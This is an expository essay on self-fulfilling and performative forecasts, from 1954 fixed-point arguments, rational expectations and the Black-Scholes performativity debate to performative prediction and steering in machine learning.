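How much this matters depends on the size of the error. In an invented version, half the farmers believe the forecast and the rest expect the previous season's price, which starts at 30. With perfect forecasts, the next three prices are about 56.7, 47.8 and 50.7, approaching the equilibrium of 50. If the forecast is always six too high, they are about 54.7, 46.4 and 49.2, approaching 48.5. The price then settles below equilibrium, but by only a quarter of the forecaster's error. Errors that varied from season to season would keep the price moving.

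Better information may not solve the problem. Jordan found that even a statistically correct forecast may exist only for very narrow data, so adding data could leave the forecaster with no correct forecast to publish. The farm example doesn't show this difficulty because its forecaster knows everything and the price is certain.

Palacio-Vera is more hopeful about one kind of ignorance. In his model, people learn from their mistakes, so the forecaster may not need to know how many believe the forecast. Each person expects a share $Z$ of the others to act in a certain way, sees the actual share $Y$, and revises:

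$$Z_{t+1} = Z_t + \alpha(Y_t - Z_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

Suppose drivers who want to avoid the crowd (hermits) choose between two equally good roads. If they expect 60% of traffic on the first road, only 40% takes it. Drivers who correct half their error ($\alpha = 0.5$) expect 50% the next day, and traffic divides evenly. If they correct all of it ($\alpha = 1$), they expect 40%, 60% takes the first road, and traffic keeps swinging between 40% and 60%. As long as the correction is partial, traffic settles at a level that depends on the roads, not on drivers' initial beliefs. A forecast of an even split therefore comes true eventually, even if few drivers believed it.

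"Eventually" is a weaker standard than Grunberg and Modigliani's, and it doesn't help with an election held only once. Palacio-Vera also requires a single, stable equilibrium that people reach before circumstances change.

Among trackers, who copy others, mistaken beliefs do not correct themselves in this way, and credibility becomes decisive. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster announces that seven eighths of a group will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half of whatever share is announced. The forecaster can privately and correctly predict seven sixteenths, even though the public forecast is false.

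### More than one correct forecast

The theorem promises at least one fixed point, and there may be several. Let $P$ be the forecast share of a bank's depositors who will withdraw their money, and suppose the share who do is

$$R(P) = 3P^2 - 2P^3.$$

Setting $R(P) = P$ and rearranging gives $P(2P-1)(P-1) = 0$, so forecasts of 0, one half and 1 all come true.

| Forecast share withdrawing | Actual share withdrawing |
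|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 45% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57.5% |
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one of the three, although a forecast of no withdrawals saves a bank like Merton's and a forecast of a complete run ruins it. A cautious forecaster might reject 50%, because near that point the depositors' response magnifies any error. If the forecaster starts by publishing 55% and then keeps publishing the latest result, the forecasts move towards 100%, while if the first forecast is 45%, they move towards 0. Errors shrink near both 0 and 100%, but the curve is symmetrical, so caution gives no reason to choose between those two forecasts.

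The number of correct forecasts also depends on whether people copy or oppose the forecast. If a higher forecast never raises the outcome, as with hermits, there is at most one correct forecast, because the outcome stays level or falls as the forecast rises. There may be none if the outcome drops suddenly at some forecast. If a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, as with trackers, there is always at least one correct forecast and there may be many. In Palacio-Vera's version with only trackers, every forecast that people fully believe comes true.

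### Forecasts that are right on average

Perdomo's forecaster publishes predictions about many people, observes what happens to each, and learns from the errors, instead of calculating a single forecast in advance. Each person's outcome $y$ may depend in any way, even with jumps, on their characteristics $x$ and the published prediction $p$, as long as it stays within known bounds.

One method he uses is the K29 algorithm, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. Leaving out the characteristics $x$, it works as follows. Before publishing, the forecaster considers each possible forecast $p$ and adds up the errors from earlier rounds, giving weight $k(p,p_i)$ to the round in which the forecast was $p_i$:

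$$S(p) = \sum_i k(p,p_i)\,(y_i - p_i).$$

When the weights favour similar forecasts, $S(p)$ is positive if forecasts near $p$ have tended to be too low and negative if they have tended to be too high. If $S(1)$ is zero or more, the forecaster publishes 1. If $S(0)$ is zero or less, they publish 0. Otherwise $S$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and the forecaster publishes a $p$ where $S(p) = 0$.

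Such a $p$ exists by the intermediate value theorem, which also proves the one-variable case of the 1954 theorem but is applied here to $S$ instead of $R$. The forecaster makes $S$ continuous by choosing continuous weights, so people's reactions don't have to be continuous.

The forecaster chooses $p$ so that the new error never reinforces the accumulated ones. After $n$ rounds the total error is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{n}$ and the average error at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many observations halve the bound on the average. For later predictions, the forecaster picks one of the $n$ past rounds at random and uses the forecasting rule from that round.

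These random forecasts are correct in the sense that

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x,p)(y-p)]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

for every test $c$ in a chosen collection. If $c$ is always 1, the average forecast must be within $\varepsilon$ of the average outcome. Other tests check the same thing for particular kinds of people or ranges of forecasts.

In the election with the jump, a forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 49.9% or 50.1%. The candidate gets 60% after the first forecast and 40% after the second. Over many tosses, the forecasts and results both average 50%, although every forecast misses by 10.1 points. A critic who separated the forecasts at exactly 50% would find that all the lower ones were too low and all the higher ones too high. A test that varies continuously with the forecast gives the two numbers almost the same weight if they are close enough, so it cannot separate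 them in this way.

The method also needs many observations of the same reaction. A hospital that predicts illness for thousands of patients could collect them, but a pollster forecasting a single election could not.

Perdomo himself shows that forecasts can be correct in this sense and still be uninformative. In his example, an event either happens or doesn't. If the forecast is 50% or less, the event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast, and if the forecast is higher, the probability is one point below it. No fixed forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who randomly publishes either 50% or a number just above it is right on average and passes every continuous test to within a small error. But the event then happens about half the time, and the forecasts' average squared error is about 0.25, the same as guessing 50% for every toss of a coin, so they explain none of the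 variation in outcomes.

A forecast of 0% would be slightly too low, because the event would still happen in 1% of cases, but its average squared error would be only 0.01. A forecast of 100% would have the same error, since the event would then happen in 99% of cases. Both are far better predictions than the calibrated one, because publishing them makes the outcome nearly certain. Although they are equally accurate, if the event is heart disease, the forecast of 0% keeps almost everyone healthy and the forecast of 100% makes almost everyone ill.

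## What later work on performativity kept and changed

### Rational expectations

In the farm example, farmers wrongly expect a price of 70 until a forecaster corrects them. The American economist John Muth, in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), questioned whether they would stay wrong for long. Anyone who knew that the price was heading for 30 could profit by speculating, running a farm, or selling forecasts to the farmers. These opportunities disappear once the farmers' average expectation matches the prediction of economic theory. Muth proposed that firms' average expectations in real markets roughly match this prediction, and called such expectations "rational". He claimed only that individual errors largely cancel out, not that every farmer was right or did the calculation.

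His model resembles the farm example with weather added. If one measures prices as distances from equilibrium,

$$p = -\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\,p^e - \frac{u}{\beta},$$

where $p^e$ is the price farmers expect, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly buyers and farmers respond to price, and $u$ is the effect of the weather on the harvest. The weather averages out, so farmers are right on average only if $p^e = -(\gamma/\beta)p^e$. Since $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive, $p^e$ must be zero, which means that farmers expect the equilibrium price. In the farm example, that is 50.

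This is the fixed point of the 1954 proofs, but the farmers now reach it without a forecaster. Muth concluded that a "public prediction" in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect unless it drew on inside information. Farmers already expect a price of 50, and they keep expecting it whether the published forecast is 50 or 30. The reaction function is therefore flat, with $R(P) = 50$ for every $P$, and the correct private and public predictions are the same.

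Muth had some evidence for this. If farmers expected last season's price, they would expect 70 when the price was about to be 30, and 30 when it was about to be 70, so expected and actual prices would move in opposite directions. In surveys they moved in the same direction, though people expected smaller changes than occurred. Muth's theory also predicts these smaller expected changes, because nobody can foresee the part of a change that is due to chance.

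Muth cited Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 paper and thanked Modigliani for comments. He did not cite Simon's election paper of the same year, although Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, describe his work as built on Simon's proof as well. He did not need a fixed-point theorem, because he could solve his linear equations directly. He cited Simon mainly to disagree with him. Simon had argued in 1959 that assuming rationality led economists to theories that did not fit the facts, and Muth replied that their models did not assume enough rationality. Polakow and colleagues report, citing the historian of economics Wade Hands, that both Simon and Modigliani took a negative view of rational expectations.

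Polakow and colleagues also complain that Muth assumed, without giving a reason, that predictions have no effect on markets. This is a little unfair, because he did give a reason, which was that people could profit from knowing better. But that reason is weaker where more than one forecast can come true. QuantEcon's teaching chapter *Expectations and Behavior* has an example about money. In a version with invented numbers, there are 100 units of money, and people want to hold twice today's price level minus the level they expect next period. If the price level is 100 and everyone expects it to stay there, it does. But if it starts at 101 and everyone expects 102, 104, 108 and so on, those forecasts also come true exactly. Nobody can profit from knowing better in either case, so Muth's argument can't be used to tell which one will happen.

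### From the Oedipus effect to Barnesian performativity

Sociologists and philosophers were more interested in how ideas change the world than in whether a forecaster could allow for the change. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the predicted event, including influence that makes the prediction fail. He named it after the king in Greek myth whose father tried to escape a prophecy and so helped to fulfil it. In 1983 the sociologist Barry Barnes used "bootstrapped induction" for beliefs that are true because people hold them, such as the belief that a metal disc is money, which is true if people treat it as money.

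Biggs describes both terms as Merton's concept rediscovered or renamed. This is evidence that the ideas are similar, but not that Merton influenced the later work, and Barnes's idea is only loosely similar. People who accept a coin usually know that it has value because others will accept it. Since they aren't misreading the situation, money doesn't meet Biggs's own criterion for a self-fulfilling prophecy, and neither does driving on the left.

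Influence is easier to document in the work of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), he named "Barnesian performativity" after Barnes and explained how it differed from Merton's concept. Barnesian performativity occurs when using an economic model makes the economy more like the model. If using the model makes the economy less like it, MacKenzie calls this "counterperformativity". He distinguishes both from weaker cases, in which using a model has no effect, or has effects that don't change how accurate the model is.

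The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the word "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting it, such as "I apologise". Maki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, objects that the wider use blurs an important difference. Saying "I apologise" is itself the apology, whereas a pricing formula has an effect only when traders act on it, through ordinary cause and effect.

Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, worries instead that it is not very interesting to show that people "perform" a particular market. In a weak sense they perform every market, since a Chicago exchange, unlike Halley's comet, could not carry on without people. MacKenzie makes the stronger claim that prices moved towards a formula because traders used it. This claim is worth testing because it could be false.

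### The Black-Scholes formula before and after 1987

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what one should cost, and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, derived the same result in another way. For an option that can be used only on its final day, on a share that pays no dividends, the price is

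$$C = S\,N(d_1) - Ke^{-rT}N(d_2),$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r+\sigma^2/2)T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}.$$

Here $S$ is the share's price, $K$ the set price, $T$ the time left in years, $r$ the interest rate and $N(x)$ the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The share's volatility, $\sigma$, is how much its price fluctuates over a year. The argument behind the formula is that a trader could copy the option's payoff by continually adjusting a holding of shares and borrowed money. The option must cost the same as the copy, or someone could make a riskless profit.

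Traders can look up every input to the model except the volatility. Economists therefore test the model by working backwards from an option's market price to the volatility that would produce it. If the model is right, options on the same share with different set prices should give the same volatility.

The world's first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in the year the formula appeared. The formula fitted prices only approximately at first, but MacKenzie reports that the fit improved rapidly during the 1970s. The economist Mark Rubinstein used the exchange's records for 1976 to 1978 and found a fit that was good by the standards of social science. The fit was even better for options on share indices in the early 1980s. An exact fit was impossible because the same option could sell at several prices at once. In one typical case, while Polaroid shares stayed at $37.50, one option contract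 sold for $3.25, eight for $3.375 and one for $3.50.

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% and the S&P 500 by about 20%. If volatility is 20% a year, the standard deviation of a day's movement is about 1.3%, so a fall of 20% is more than fifteen standard deviations, which is practically impossible in the model. After the crash, traders charged more for protection against another one. If a share now trades at 100, the model price of the right to sell it at 80 in three months' time is about 4 cents at a volatility of 20% and about 40 cents at 30%, ignoring interest. Since the crash, options like this have typically sold at prices that imply a higher volatility than the prices of options to trade at close to the current share price. This "volatility skew" is inconsistent with the model, and MacKenzie found in 2006 that it had not faded.

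MacKenzie offers two explanations for the good fit before the crash. Market conditions slowly came closer to the model's assumptions, such as trading without costs. Traders also used the model to buy relatively cheap options and sell relatively expensive ones, which pushed prices towards the model's values. One of the economists who developed the model sold traders sheets of these values. This trading removed the same discrepancies that Rubinstein's tests measured.

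The skew is evidence against the simpler explanation that the formula was right all along and traders took a few years to learn it, because prices moved away from the formula and stayed away. But the skew doesn't show that use of the formula caused the earlier fit. Cheaper trading might have caused much of that fit, and there was no comparable exchange whose traders lacked the formula. MacKenzie calls his own account a conjecture.

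Use of the theory may also have helped to end its success. Before the crash, some fund managers bought "portfolio insurance", which applied option theory and was meant to keep a portfolio's value above a floor by selling as the market fell. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* uses the crash as its main example of hedging that undermines the price movements a model assumes. But in 2006 MacKenzie had concluded that it seemed impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance had worsened the crash.

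### Beliefs and tools

Biggs treats Barnesian performativity as another name for self-fulfilling prophecy and describes the option model as self-fulfilling for a time. The French sociologist Michel Callon, whose work MacKenzie built on, denies that performativity and self-fulfilling prophecy are the same. A prophecy works through people's beliefs, but Callon thinks tools and institutions matter as well. He regards economics as a set of instruments and practices that help to build markets, as MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu (2007) explain in *Do Economists Make Markets?* A model built into a computer program can affect prices even if the traders using the program doubt the model or have never heard of it.

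Callon's other objection is that a model need not start out false. MacKenzie makes a similar point by imagining that an algebra mistake had led Black and Scholes to publish a formula that gave half or double the price. Traders who relied on it would have kept losing money to those who did not, so it could not have stayed in use for long.

If that is right, the option model meets Biggs's own test poorly, because the test requires that a different belief would have made itself true instead. A badly wrong formula would have failed, so the real one must have succeeded partly on its merits. But the pattern of prices after 1987 also lasted, which suggests that a market can sustain more than one pattern, though not every pattern.

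Biggs's other financial example fits his definition less well than he thinks. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, share prices reflect all relevant information. Early tests found that shares in small firms gave higher returns than shares in large ones, contrary to the hypothesis. Investors, including the economist who proposed the hypothesis, then bought shares in small firms, and later tests no longer found the difference. Biggs compares this to a bank run, in which a belief gives people a reason to make it true. But these investors believed the hypothesis was wrong about small firms, and by acting on that belief they made that belief false and the hypothesis more accurate. "Performativity" describes this case better than "self-fulfilling prophecy" does.

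### Performative prediction

In machine learning, researchers usually train a model on past data and assume that new data will follow the same pattern. People may change the pattern by acting on the model's predictions. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it. Work on performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues began in 2020, lets the distribution of the data depend on the model in use.

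Hardt and Mendler-Dünner begin their survey of performative prediction with Morgenstern and the 1954 theorem, and they say that a central ambition is to bring the sociological concept of performativity into machine learning.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data once people are using it. $\text{Risk}(\theta, D)$ is the model's average error on data from $D$. A model $\theta_S$ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that $\theta_S$ produces:

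$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_S)).$$

A model $\theta_O$ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error once each model's own effect is counted:

$$\theta_O \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing one moves the chance halfway towards the forecast. The model here is a single number, the forecast. Its error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

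| Published forecast | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The 60% forecast is stable, and it is the fixed point that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon would have looked for. But the 100% forecast is optimal. Although the event then happens only 80% of the time, the error is lower than with the 60% forecast because the 100% forecast makes the event easier to predict.

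A forecaster who starts at 100% and keeps retraining on the results publishes 80%, then 70%, then 65%, and approaches 60%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem that retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure has suitable mathematical properties. Unlike the 1954 proofs, this theorem provides a way to find the solution, but it needs stronger assumptions than continuity.

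Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three differences from the 1954 setting:

1. Machine learning does not presuppose that a perfect private prediction is possible. In 1954, a correct public forecast had no error at all, so nothing could beat it. If some error is unavoidable, a stable model may not be optimal.
2. People may change the characteristics a model uses as well as the outcome it predicts. For example, a loan applicant might close a credit card to get a better score without becoming any more likely to repay.
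3. Predictions about individuals do the influencing, where in 1954 it was a single forecast of a price or a vote.

### Learning and steering

A model can therefore achieve a low error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means finding the patterns in the data as they are, and steering means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, the error of a new model $\theta$ is

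$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \bigl[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\bigr].$$

The first term is the new model's error under current conditions, and the bracket is the change in error due to steering. In the example, replacing a forecast of 60% with one of 100% gives a first term of 0.40, much higher than the present error of 0.24. But steering then cuts the error by 0.20, so the new forecast's final error is 0.20, lower than the old one's.

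This can happen without anyone intending it. Ordinary retraining leads back to 60%, because the forecaster treats the latest data as fixed at each step. But a company that tested several forecasts on the public and kept the one with the lowest error would choose 100%.

Paying forecasters for accuracy creates the same temptation. Forecasting contests often use "proper" scoring rules, under which forecasters normally expect the best score if they report the probability they believe. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proved that these rules can fail to reward honest reports when forecasts affect events. Chan studied the kind of influence in the example and another kind, in which extreme forecasts push the probability towards 50%. In both, a forecaster can do better under any strictly proper rule by misreporting, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or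 100%.

Fines reduce the temptation to misreport but don't remove it. If the expected fine equals the squared distance between the published forecast and the honest one, the most profitable forecast in the example falls from 100% to 65%. Chan's solution is to pay forecasters a fixed fee and fine them for misreporting. This removes their reason to steer the outcome, but it also leaves them no reward for learning the true probability. An auditor must also be able to recognise a dishonest forecast, and Chan admits that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm.

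Institutions often want their predictions to have an effect, although these schemes treat influence as a problem. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) draws on Callon and MacKenzie to argue that institutions should judge a model by whether it has the effects they want, compared with what they were doing before. One of its examples is software that identifies police officers at risk of misconduct or other harmful incidents so that supervisors can intervene. If a warning leads a supervisor to prevent the incident, the software has worked, even though the prediction is wrong and Morgenstern would have called such a forecast worthless.
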